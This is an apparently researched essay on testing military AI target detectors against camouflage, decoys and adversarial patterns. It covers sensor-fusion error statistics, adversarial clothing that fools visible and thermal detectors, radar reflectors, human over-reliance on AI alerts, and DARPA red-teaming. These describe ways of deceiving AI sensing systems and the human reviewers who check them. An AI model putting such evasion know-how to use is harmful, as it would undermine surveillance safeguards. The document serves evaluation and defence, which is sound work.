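The law of armed conflict allows most of these tricks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means deliberately betraying his confidence in a legal protection. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules also prohibit perfidy.

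A soldier who hides under a cardboard box and then opens fire has used a ruse. If he instead pretends to be wounded and shoots an enemy who comes to help, he has committed perfidy. Surprise is lawful in both cases, but the second trick exploits a rule that protects the wounded. If such tricks became common, troops would stop helping anyone on the ground.

A detector can make the same kind of error whether a disguise is lawful or unlawful. If a crew disguises a tank as an army truck, the detector may report a truck, and the disguise is lawful because the enemy may attack army trucks too. If the crew disguises the tank as an ambulance and fires from it, the detector may report an ambulance, but the crew may be committing a war crime. An attack boat disguised as a pleasure craft is a harder legal case, partly because the law of naval warfare has long tolerated some disguises that would be illegal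 on land.

Software makes the definition of perfidy harder to apply. A drone programmed to hold fire when it detects a red cross has no confidence in the legal sense, although its designers relied on the emblem. If fighters in a fake ambulance then shoot down only the drone, they have not killed, injured or captured anyone, so the rule on perfidy may not cover the attack. Their misuse of the red cross would still be illegal under a separate rule.

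Testers have reason to include tricks that a lawful army would avoid, because some opponents break the law and because defending against such tricks can endanger the people whom the law protects. Suppose 100 ambulances use a road and one is fake. A detector flags the fake 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average it flags about six vehicles, about five of which are real ambulances. An alert could justify a closer look, but attacking flagged vehicles automatically would mostly hit medical crews and their patients.

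Testers can stage these cases in a simulator without injuring anyone or painting a red cross on an armed vehicle. They also need to include honest cases, because an activity recogniser trained on many feigned surrenders might learn to treat raised hands as a sign of attack. Its test should contain far more genuine surrenders than false ones, and testers should count how many of the people genuinely surrendering it would have marked as targets.

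## Deceiving several sensors and a human reviewer at once

When soldiers in the Alaskan exercise left radios transmitting in empty areas, the opposing side sent a drone to check. Without the heated tents, the drone would have found nothing warm, and its report would have contradicted the radio signals. Any extra sensor can supply a competing observable, because sensors respond to different properties. For example, paint that matches a hedge does not hide a tank's warm engine or its radar echo.

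A second sensor adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first. A camera and a heat sensor on one drone share a viewpoint, so a barn roof blocks both. Shared training data can have a similar effect. If engineers trained both detectors on recordings of one exercise, in which every tank stood in the open with its engine running, both may miss a cold tank under trees. Sensor fusion software, which combines the reports, can also discard the competing observable, the evidence that contradicts the deception. If the software reports a tank only when every sensor detects one, an army hiding a tank needs to fool only one sensor.

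### "Any sensor" or "all sensors"?

Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each miss 20 per cent of tanks and wrongly report a tank at 10 per cent of empty sites, and that their errors are independent. An "any" rule reports a tank if at least one sensor does, so it misses a tank only when both sensors miss it, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An "all" rule reports a tank only if both sensors do, so it misses 36 per cent of tanks (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The "any" rule wrongly reports a tank at 19 per cent of empty sites, compared with 1 per cent for the "all" rule.

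Now suppose that 10 per cent of the tanks stand under dense trees, where both sensors always miss them, and that 5 per cent of the empty sites contain something that always makes both report a tank, such as a warm bulldozer. Each sensor still misses 20 per cent of all tanks and reports a tank at 10 per cent of all empty sites, because it makes fewer errors elsewhere. The two sensors' remaining errors are independent.

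| Rule | Tanks missed, independent errors | Tanks missed, correlated errors | False reports, independent errors | False reports, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 4% | 11% | 19% | 15% |
| All sensors | 36% | 29% | 1% | 5% |

When the sensors' errors are correlated, the "any" rule misses almost three times as many tanks, and the "all" rule produces five times as many false reports. These are the errors each rule is otherwise best at preventing. Testers who measured each sensor separately would not notice the difference, because their results would be the same with or without the correlation.

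The better rule also depends on the deception. Suppose a net makes the camera miss 95 per cent of tanks but does not affect the heat sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent, the "any" rule misses 19 per cent of these tanks and the "all" rule misses 96 per cent. If an inflatable tank instead fools the camera 95 per cent of the time and the heat sensor 10 per cent of the time, the "any" rule reports a tank in about 96 per cent of cases and the "all" rule in fewer than 10 per cent.

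### RAND's radar reflectors

Synthetic-aperture radar is a useful second sensor because it works at night and can penetrate vegetation. It sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into one detailed picture. Analysts need special training to read these pictures, so armies have a strong reason to automate the work.

In the same RAND study as the Jeep test, Zhang and colleagues tried to hide vehicles from a radar detector with corner reflectors. These are cheap metal objects with three faces at right angles, which send radar waves back towards their source. A reflector a foot (30 centimetres) wide can appear as a spot bright enough to obscure nearby objects. The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in public radar images. They then calculated what such a reflector would look like and added it to the images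 digitally.

The detector scored 57 mAP on the unaltered images and 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. With reflectors at random places in the scene it still scored 57, so bright spots alone did not cause the drop. After the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56 on vehicles that carried them. On a few images, they also tried every possible position for three reflectors. The most harmful arrangement put them close together near one vehicle.

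Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because the defender can retrain the model and because bright spots attract attention. But the retraining result covers only reflectors at the centre of a vehicle. An army could move them or use larger ones, which the researchers expect could obscure a whole scene. An army might also want bright spots to draw the enemy's attention to the wrong place. The tests with randomly placed reflectors do not rule out that use, because low-confidence false positives barely affect mAP.

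A transmitter that inserts false objects into the radar picture could deceive both software and analysts. Zhang and colleagues see no reason for an enemy with such equipment to use a signal that fools only the software. They left this method to a separate study because it requires, among other things, accurate tracking of the radar.

The third sensor in the RAND study intercepted radio transmissions, and software identified the speakers by their voices. The software identified Chinese speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. A computed attack reduced this to 70 per cent, but adding static reduced it to 56 and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32. The comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because the computed attack was designed for software that transcribes speech. Even so, cutting the sampling rate by 10 per cent reduced accuracy significantly, and according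 to the researchers a listener would not notice the change.

### What a car accident shows about fusion

Zhang and colleagues expected that combining sensors would defeat most computed attacks, because they thought each attack worked on only one type of sensor. A patch printed to fool a camera, for example, would not fool a radar. They did not test this with their own three sensors, but examined an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

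The car carried a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. Two of the three failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, so Zhang and colleagues argue that a majority vote would have failed as well. The pedestrian was crossing away from any marked crossing, and a case that is unusual for one sensor may also be unusual for another. But they interpret the investigators' report to mean that the car accepted each sensor's detections as they came in, without combining them. The accident is therefore good evidence that sensors can fail together, but it tests neither a voting rule nor deliberate deception.

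Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it also discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It did this at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a running record of objects and matches each new detection to it, regardless of the detection's label. Uber later made a similar change, which according to the investigators would have prevented the collision. But keeping a long record can help a deceiver, because the system can transfer a real gun's label to the decoy that replaces it overnight.

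### Nets and clothes for more than one sensor

Multispectral nets are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor at once. Besides printed colours, they typically have coatings that reduce the heat a sensor can pick up and fibres that absorb or scatter radar waves. In the TNO experiment, multispectral camouflage lowered the detector's score less than ordinary nets or branches did, but the test used ordinary photographs, which do not show the covering's effect on heat or radar images. How well a net hides heat also depends on what the vehicle has been doing, because a tank that has just driven for an hour can warm the net from below.

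Research on computed attacks has paid more attention to clothing than to nets. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews work on surveillance cameras and lists patches, garments, stickers and heated bulbs as ways to carry an attack, but not nets. The omission is understandable because the review is mainly about detecting people, but it means this research offers little help in predicting how well a net hides a tank from a detector that combines sensors.

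The clothing results contradict RAND's view that computed attacks affect only one sensor. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers made from printed fabric with patches of thin aluminium film. The print affects the visible-light camera, and the film hides body heat from the thermal camera. A program chose the print's colours and the film's positions together. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from a phone camera and a thermal camera, and the researchers collected 5,220 pairs of images.

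The table gives the percentage of people that each system missed. The random pattern serves as a matched control.

| System | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimised clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the two images | 15.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Combines features inside the network | 19.6 | 21.5 | 76.5 |
| Combines the final predictions | 15.3 | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| Camera alone | 9.4 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
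| Heat sensor alone | 11.6 | 9.7 | 64.4 |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so nearly all of the increase comes from the pattern's design. Fusion gave no visible protection, although the single-sensor detectors were built differently and may have been better. The last two rows do not show how an "any sensor" rule would have performed, because the table does not include how often both detectors missed the same person. They would both miss about 39 per cent of people in the optimised clothes if their errors were independent, and could miss as many as 61 per cent if they tended to fail in the same frames.

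The researchers had full access to these detectors while optimising the clothes. In simulation, clothes optimised against several detectors also hid people from detectors not used in the optimisation, in 76 to 99 per cent of cases. All the physical tests took place within 15 metres, so they are weak evidence that the clothes would hide someone from a drone at 100 metres, where squares of fabric 2.5 centimetres wide would blur together.

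Another attack makes the sensors disagree about where an object is. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests it on drone images of vehicles. One detector that combines visible and infrared images scored 88 mAP on the original images and 85 with a random patch. Two earlier camouflage patterns, designed only for visible images, lowered the score to 67 and 75, even with a simulated infrared counterpart added. The new attack, which adds a patch and slightly shifts the vehicle in the infrared image, lowered it to 22.

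The shift exploits the fusion software's reliance on both sensors showing an object in the same place. But the researchers made it by cutting the vehicle out of the infrared image file, filling the hole and pasting the vehicle back slightly to one side, which paint cannot do. An army might attempt something similar by insulating a truck and placing a heater beside it, although nobody has shown that this works. The researchers note that sensors with different exposure times or frame rates can produce a mismatch when something moves, so the weakness could cause errors even without an enemy trying to deceive the system.

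Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal images as a warning. This might catch the shifted truck, because each sensor still shows a vehicle. It would not catch a person whom both sensors miss, because the two results would agree. Someone would also need to investigate the warning.

### Patterns that people notice

A computed patch can hide a truck from a detector and still be obvious to a person viewing the image. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) asked whether such patches count as camouflage. Van Etten optimised 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans, pasted them into drone images, and trained a second model to detect the patches themselves.

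The vehicle detector scored 0.55 without patches and 0.38 on average with them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The patch finder scored 0.68, so the patches were on average 24 per cent easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Large, opaque patches fooled the vehicle detector best but were also the easiest to find. A defender could therefore run both models and treat a detected patch as a sign that something was under it.

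Two black and white patches evaded the patch finder, which scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, and also lowered the vehicle detector's scores to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the ten patches in the finder's training set. If so, the finder has the same weakness as a detector tested on unfamiliar paint. No people took part in the experiment, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that human analysts would notice the patches.

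*VFACamou*, published in 2026, describes clothing patterns meant to mislead both a detector and a person. A program optimises the patterns to fool a detector while keeping them close to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. The clothes hid a person from several detectors in drone video. The researchers measured how natural the clothes look by calculating how closely their colours match the surroundings, but did not ask anyone to look for the wearer. The colour requirement raised this similarity from 64 to 75 per cent.

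Zhu, Ming and colleagues also call their patches stealthy based on a calculation that compares the patched part of a vehicle with the original. Patches styled as rust, dried mud and a floral pattern all scored about 0.97 out of 1. But an analyst would probably find a floral pattern on a truck more unusual than mud, unless the pattern was too faint to make out.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* makes a more cautious claim about its angular camouflage patterns. They should be less noticeable than ordinary patches, but the paper does not claim that people will overlook them and leaves that question to controlled studies. It also cites work by Van der Burg and colleagues, who found that standard detectors can predict fairly well how easily people spot camouflage, except at close range. If so, people and detectors tend to miss the same well-camouflaged soldiers, and a human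 reviewer is a less independent check than it might appear.

Another way to get past a human observer is to hide the adversarial pattern until it is needed. The 2025 paper *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* describes clothes that look plain black until a heating layer warms them above 30 °C. The black layer then turns transparent and reveals a computed pattern, which degrades detection by both visible and infrared systems. A guard who saw the wearer a minute earlier would have had no reason for suspicion. On a hot day, the pattern might appear even with the heating layer off.

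### How far do reviewers trust the machine?

When a person reviews only the software's alerts, as in RAND's scenario, these patterns only have to fool the software. If a detector misses 60 of 100 hidden tanks, even a perfect reviewer of its alerts will find none of those 60. A reviewer who also checked a random 5 per cent of the raw footage would find about three of them. Review works much better against decoys, because each decoy that fools the detector triggers an alert that a person then checks.

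The human reviewer may or may not correct the machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to classify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After each answer, the cadets usually received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries.

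In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. For the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the civilians took the test three years earlier and did worse in the practice rounds.

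Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI gave the same answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials in total, and they count 516. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

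Doctors have done much worse than the cadets. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The difficulty of the task may explain part of the difference. The cadets could compare a visible wing with a guide, but a mammogram is often ambiguous, as is a drone's blurred image of a vehicle a kilometre away.

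*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, although their test cases carried no risk to patients. Intelligence analysts are also experts at their own task, so results from online workers may exaggerate how easily a decoy would get past an analyst.

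The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong labels less often when a correction took extra work. An analyst who can accept an alert with one click but must write a justification to reject it may therefore accept more decoys as real.

For hidden objects, the more relevant error is overlooking something because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this error because their participants always had an aircraft in front of them. The International AI Safety Report notes that people make it with older forms of automation in aviation and monitoring. In breast screening, incorrect computer prompts have led readers to miss cancers they had found without the software. A reviewer may therefore overlook a camouflaged tank even in footage they see, if the detector has not drawn a box around it.

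Distrust can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A deceiver could condition a reviewer to distrust a system by causing a week of alerts about plastic decoy launchers before a real one appears.

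## What makes a deception into a valid test

A tester can put an inflatable tank in a field, fly a drone over it and note whether the detector reports a tank. The result means little unless the tester also knows whose decision the decoy was meant to change, what the enemy could have known and spent, and how the detector scores a stack of crates in the same spot.

A valid test has five parts, which testers should write down before they collect any data. Suppose an army flies drones over a wooded valley. A detector sends alerts to analysts, who check them, and a commander moves the reserve into the valley if the analysts confirm at least eight vehicles there.

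| Part | What the testers write down | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decides, and what the opponent wants them to do | The commander leaves the reserve where it is while ten tanks gather, or sends it to an empty valley |
| Opponent | What the enemy knows and can afford | A crashed drone with last year's model on board, two weeks, and $2,000 per vehicle |
| Deception | What changes in front of the sensor | A net, a printed sheet or an inflatable tank |
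| Controls | What the detector does without the deception, or with an ordinary object in its place | A bare vehicle, a plain sheet of the same size, a stack of crates |
| Measure of failure | What the testers count, and how much is too much | Missed vehicles, false alerts and wasted reviews |

Without the first part, nobody can judge whether ten missed vehicles matter. Without a budget, the test may include a disguise that takes a crew two days to fit, or leave out an easy one that every crew could use. If the testers choose the measure after seeing the results, a seller can press for whichever number looks best.

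### Six hundred flights over a valley

The testers pick 100 sites in different surroundings and set up six conditions at each one, in random order. This takes 600 drone passes, or six working weeks at 20 passes a day. The results below are invented. An analyst who rejects a false alert has wasted a review, and one who accepts it passes the error to the commander.

| At the site | Passes | Vehicles missed | False alerts | Wasted reviews | False alerts accepted |
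|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vehicle | 100 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Vehicle with a plain sheet (matched control) | 100 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Vehicle with an optimised pattern | 100 | 17 | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| Vehicle under a net | 100 | 41 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Crates (matched control for the decoy) | 100 | – | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Decoy | 100 | – | 62 | 44 | 18 |

Compared with the bare vehicle, the optimised pattern seems to double the number of misses. Compared with the plain sheet, it adds only three. With 100 passes per condition, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about ten points either way, so the pattern might hide more vehicles than the sheet or fewer. (Comparing the two site by site would usually narrow the margin a little.)

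The testers would need about 2,300 passes per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of three points, but only about 70 for a difference of 20 points. They therefore first have to decide the smallest difference that would matter to the commander.

The pattern does far more damage through false alerts. At ten minutes per review, they waste six hours of the analysts' time, compared with one hour for the plain sheet. Counting only missed vehicles would have made the pattern look almost harmless.

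The decoy produces 62 false alerts and the crates produce nine, so most of the decoy's effect comes from its design. The analysts catch 44 of the 62, which takes them more than seven hours, but accept the other 18. The table has no matched control for the net, so it cannot show whether an old tarpaulin over the whole vehicle would have worked as well.

The test also has to connect these counts to the commander's decision. Suppose ten tanks gather in the valley, the analysts confirm every one that the detector finds, and the commander moves the reserve if at least eight are confirmed. If the detector finds 92 per cent of bare tanks, it has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least eight. If it finds 59 per cent of tanks under nets, that chance falls to 15 per cent. A 33-point drop in detection therefore makes the commander 81 points less likely to move the reserve. This calculation treats the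 ten tanks as independent. If they share one wood and one type of net, the detector is more likely to find nearly all of them or hardly any.

Delaying detection can matter as much as preventing it. An older US Army measure, the acquisition rate, divides the share of available targets that an observer finds by the time spent finding them. If a camouflage net increases the time needed to find six of ten tanks from two minutes to six, the rate falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per minute, even though the observer still misses four tanks.

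### What can a test with no successes prove?

The printed decal failed in all 21 attempts on model vehicles. Its 13.3 per cent bound comes from a formula that testers can apply to any run of failures.

If a deception works with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

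(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in 20. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Independent trials, no successes | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A buyer who wants to be confident that a decal works less than 1 per cent of the time needs to see it fail 299 times in a row. A drone that records 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of the truck in ten seconds, but successive frames are so alike that the decal tends to work or fail in all of them together. In the worst case, the ten seconds amount to a single trial, and if the decal fails, the buyer can conclude with the same confidence only that it works less than 95 per cent of the time.

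Suppose the testers fly 20 separate passes, record 300 frames on each, and the decal never works. Counting frames gives 6,000 trials and an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on the decal's success rate, whereas counting passes gives 14 per cent. The right bound may lie in between, but the testers cannot estimate how closely the frames are linked when every result is the same. It is safer to count passes, and to change the vehicle, the site and the time of day between them.

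The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If five of 100 sites were under trees and the deception failed at all 100, the overall bound is 3 per cent, but the bound for sites under trees is 45 per cent. An enemy who suspects that the deception works under trees can park every vehicle there.

### Rounds in which each side responds

A single test measures one stage of a contest between deceivers and defenders. In an adaptive test, the deceivers choose a deception within their budget and the testers measure its effect. Next, the defenders may retrain the detector, change its threshold or send a second sensor, and the testers measure again at new sites. The deceivers then respond to what they could plausibly have observed, such as which vehicles the drones followed.

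Whoever moves last in adaptive rounds has an advantage, so testers should report the score after each side's move. For example, if a camouflage net hides 41 of 100 vehicles before the detector is retrained and 12 afterward, they should report both numbers. Adaptive rounds also make it harder to compare two detectors, because the deceivers may have been cleverer or luckier against one of them. Testing both detectors on the same fixed set of deceptions before the rounds begin would allow a fair comparison.

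Recovery time is the time from the first use of a deception until performance returns to an agreed level, for example within five misses per 100 of the result for bare vehicles. The defenders should get no warning, so that the measurement includes the time they take to notice the problem. Noticing may take longer than retraining, because a detector raises no alert for a vehicle it misses. The testers should also repeat the earlier conditions, since a model that has learned to find netted tanks may have begun to report haystacks as tanks. If the defenders have not recovered when a two-week test ends, the testers should record the result as "more than 14 days". Leaving such cases out of an average would make recovery look faster than it is.

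The number of extra vehicles a detector misses before it recovers depends on traffic. In the invented results, the net adds 33 misses per 100 vehicles. If 20 vehicles a day pass through the valley under nets, a detector that recovers in three days misses about 20 extra vehicles, and one that takes 20 days misses about 132.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes a process in which testers agree the scope with the system's owner, gather intelligence, attack the system, report its weaknesses, and test it again after the owner has fixed them. The researchers tried this on the AI of an uncrewed Royal Navy test boat and found it vulnerable to poisoning and adversarial patches, among other things. For some trials they ran a copy of the software on a cheaper boat, to avoid damaging the Navy's boat in a collision. The paper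 doesn't report the retests, so it gives no recovery time.

### Radar targets, dummy tanks and red teams

Military testers worked on parts of this problem long before adversarial machine learning existed. In the 1990s DARPA ran a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) to develop software that recognises vehicles in radar images. Its researchers defined "extended operating conditions" to resemble a battlefield. They changed the radar's viewing angle, partly hid the vehicles, altered their equipment, turned their movable parts and used different vehicles of the same type.

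Because the list names each change, a tester can find out which one causes a failure. If a detector recognizes a tank with a turned turret but not one with a half-hidden hull, engineers have a specific weakness to work on. The public images also include a simple artificial object with a known shape, which lets developers check that their software works at all, although most published studies leave it out. But the varied conditions don't represent an opponent's attempts to deceive, because nobody searched for the way of hiding a tank that would harm recognition most.

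Later researchers mostly used the images in easier ways. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, notes that each picture shows a single vehicle near the centre against a fairly uniform background. A standard network classified 93 per cent of the test images correctly. Milligan reports only 41 per cent on a second collection with vehicles off-centre and rotated, but that comparison is unreliable because the second set of results includes four vehicle types missing from the first. The same network could not have named types it had not been trained on.

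The background can also invalidate a test. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) reports that some recognition methods did well on MSTAR even when the targets were hidden. The software may have recognised the ground, because vehicles of one type had stood in the same place. Any test range carries the same risk if the trucks always park on gravel and the tanks on grass.

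Tests of decoys in the same decade used soldiers as observers. In the spring of 1993, the US Army tested a dummy vehicle, the Multispectral Close Combat Decoy, in live exercises between two forces at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. The testers recorded how often soldiers detected, identified and engaged the decoys, and how often they fired at other things that were not targets. The second measure gives some idea of the errors that happen without a decoy. Analysts then used the data to represent decoys in the Army's computer wargames.

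A wargame can show how a decoy affects the outcome of a battle, which a count of detections cannot. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys* (Blanks, 1994) compared wargame results and concluded that decoys improve a force's effectiveness when commanders include them in the plan of manoeuvre. That conclusion is only as reliable as the wargame's assumptions about how often a decoy fools someone. For a modern detector, those rates would have to come from new trials.

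The US armed services also ran a joint test of camouflage, concealment and deception in the early 1990s, chiefly against aircrews looking for targets on the ground. In the 1980s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found weaknesses in how the Pentagon staffed its joint test programme. About seven people there spent less than 30 per cent of their time on it. Almost all were officers on postings of two or three years, and they had not been chosen mainly for their skill in testing. GAO complained of a lack of institutional memory, which makes it easy for a later team to repeat an earlier team's mistakes.

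DARPA returned to the subject with two programmes on attacks against AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, started around 2019 and paid for defences and shared evaluation software. Despite its name, it dealt mainly with adversarial examples. The second is building a red team for AI systems in the field. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist and that most academic work ignored both physical attacks and the system around the model.

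SABER has two test systems, a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. The red team may combine physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. For each system, it has nine months and four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The score for the red team is

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack slows the ground vehicle from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and money needed to produce the attack, scaled to a common range, and a, b and c are weights that add up to one. Bastian wants R to rise by 20 per cent between the first experiment and the third, and by 40 per cent by the fourth.

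Including time and cost improves on benchmarks that ignore both, but a single score can make it unclear what has changed. Suppose P, T and C are all 0.6 and the weights are equal, so R is 1.67. If the red team halves its time and cost while the vehicle still travels at 6 kilometres an hour, R rises by 50 per cent to 2.5 without any further harm to the vehicle. Testers should publish the three numbers separately.

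The design also lacks an obvious control. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with these tools will assess systems better than one without them, but the plan compares the team's results with those from its own first experiment. Part of any improvement may therefore come from nine months of practice on one vehicle.

DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out some of the rules. The red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, which should show how much that knowledge helps. It must consider effects on more than one sensor, and its score also depends on decisions by a person who supervises the system. It learns from one experiment to the next, but there is no "back-and-forth" with the team that runs the target. The programme does not include improving the target's defences, although the target's owners will get feedback.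 Therefore, only the red team adapts between rounds, and the experiments will not measure recovery time. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense (DoD) sets out the most specific American rules in a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The manual requires a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see (DoD, 2024). The set must include unfamiliar examples and should grow over time. The test agencies maintain it with help from a "trusted agent" and must reserve it for their own use. Test plans must also cover how people and machines work together, including whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

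The same manual requires tests of whether a system can survive attack to include evasion, which it defines as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. That definition is broad enough to cover a net or an inflatable tank. But the manual requires no minimum number of trials and no matched control, so a programme could satisfy it with a few printed patches. It also excludes generative AI for now, so it does not cover a model that summarises drone video.

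A companion manual, DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), comes closer to doctrine. It tells testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous" courses of action, based on current intelligence. It separates cooperative tests, in which testers and owners look for weaknesses under agreed conditions, from adversarial tests, in which an emulated enemy attacks while a unit carries out its mission. Testers must also evaluate how long it takes to restore a damaged system and resume the mission. The manual covers every kind of weapon and threat and does not explain how to apply this to a detector, but retraining is the natural equivalent of repair.

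DoD's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that early tests examine "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as it deserves. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial and continuous testing among its methods. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), has since issued *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), but that manual concerns attacks through computers and networks. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the autonomous weapons directive, on which the 2024 AI manual is partly based, so the manual's requirements may change.

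The published British and NATO requirements are less detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence has a general directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, and NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for shared testing across the alliance. Neither appears to set out a procedure for testing detectors against camouflage or decoys. The Plymouth scheme is academic work, although it draws on security principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

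### How a careful test can still mislead

Staging is the hardest problem to avoid. On a range, crews park where the safety officer allows, put up nets without coming under fire and leave few tracks. Staging can make a deception look better than it is, because a tired crew in the rain would leave a barrel showing. It can also make the deception look worse if the range has no barns or wrecks to hide among. Testers can reduce the problem by giving a real unit a mission and a budget and letting it decide where to hide.

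Test material also leaks into training. A developer who has never seen the test images may still have trained on pictures of the same nets, the same five tanks or the same range. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each score shows developers which changes helped. After 50 attempts, the best score may reflect luck as much as skill. The National Academies add a military reason for keeping test data separate, which is that an enemy who reads it, even without changing anything, can look for situations in which the detector fails.

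Secrecy protects against this. Participants in SABER's experiments need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. The National Academies recommend classifying some of this research because the enemy's AI may have the same weaknesses. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the controls or the number of independent trials, and an ally may buy a detector without learning how it failed elsewhere. Testers could publish the design, sample sizes and recovery times while keeping the patterns and sites secret.

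People who know the answer can also spoil a test. An analyst who has heard that decoys are coming will look longer at every tank. If the officer who placed the decoys also judges doubtful alerts, they may give the detector too much or too little credit. Analysts and scorers should therefore not know which condition they are looking at, and the test should use a location log to establish what stood at each site.

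Even analysts who know nothing about a particular site learn from the test cases how often to expect a real vehicle. In the valley test, two thirds of the passes include one. In ordinary surveillance, it might be one pass in 100. At the detector's detection rate for bare vehicles, and with about five false alerts per 100 passes, 1,000 ordinary passes would produce about nine real alerts and 50 false ones. An analyst who rejects five of every six alerts all week may dismiss a real tank that they would have accepted in the test. Mixing the test cases into a normal week's footage would measure this effect, but the test would take much longer.

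## Is doctrine the richer threat model?

Mixing test cases into ordinary surveillance footage takes months, so testers can try only a few kinds of attack and have to choose them well. The argument for choosing them from deception doctrine has four premises:

1. A test of a fielded system should cover what its opponents are likely to do.
2. Those opponents use camouflage, decoys and feints more readily than computed perturbations.
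3. These deceptions cause failures that benchmark scores do not predict.
4. Testers can repeat the deceptions closely enough to compare one system with another.

The claim about prediction matters most, because if a benchmark score predicted how well a detector performs against nets and decoys, buyers could skip six weeks of test flights over a valley.

### Likely attacks and harmful ones

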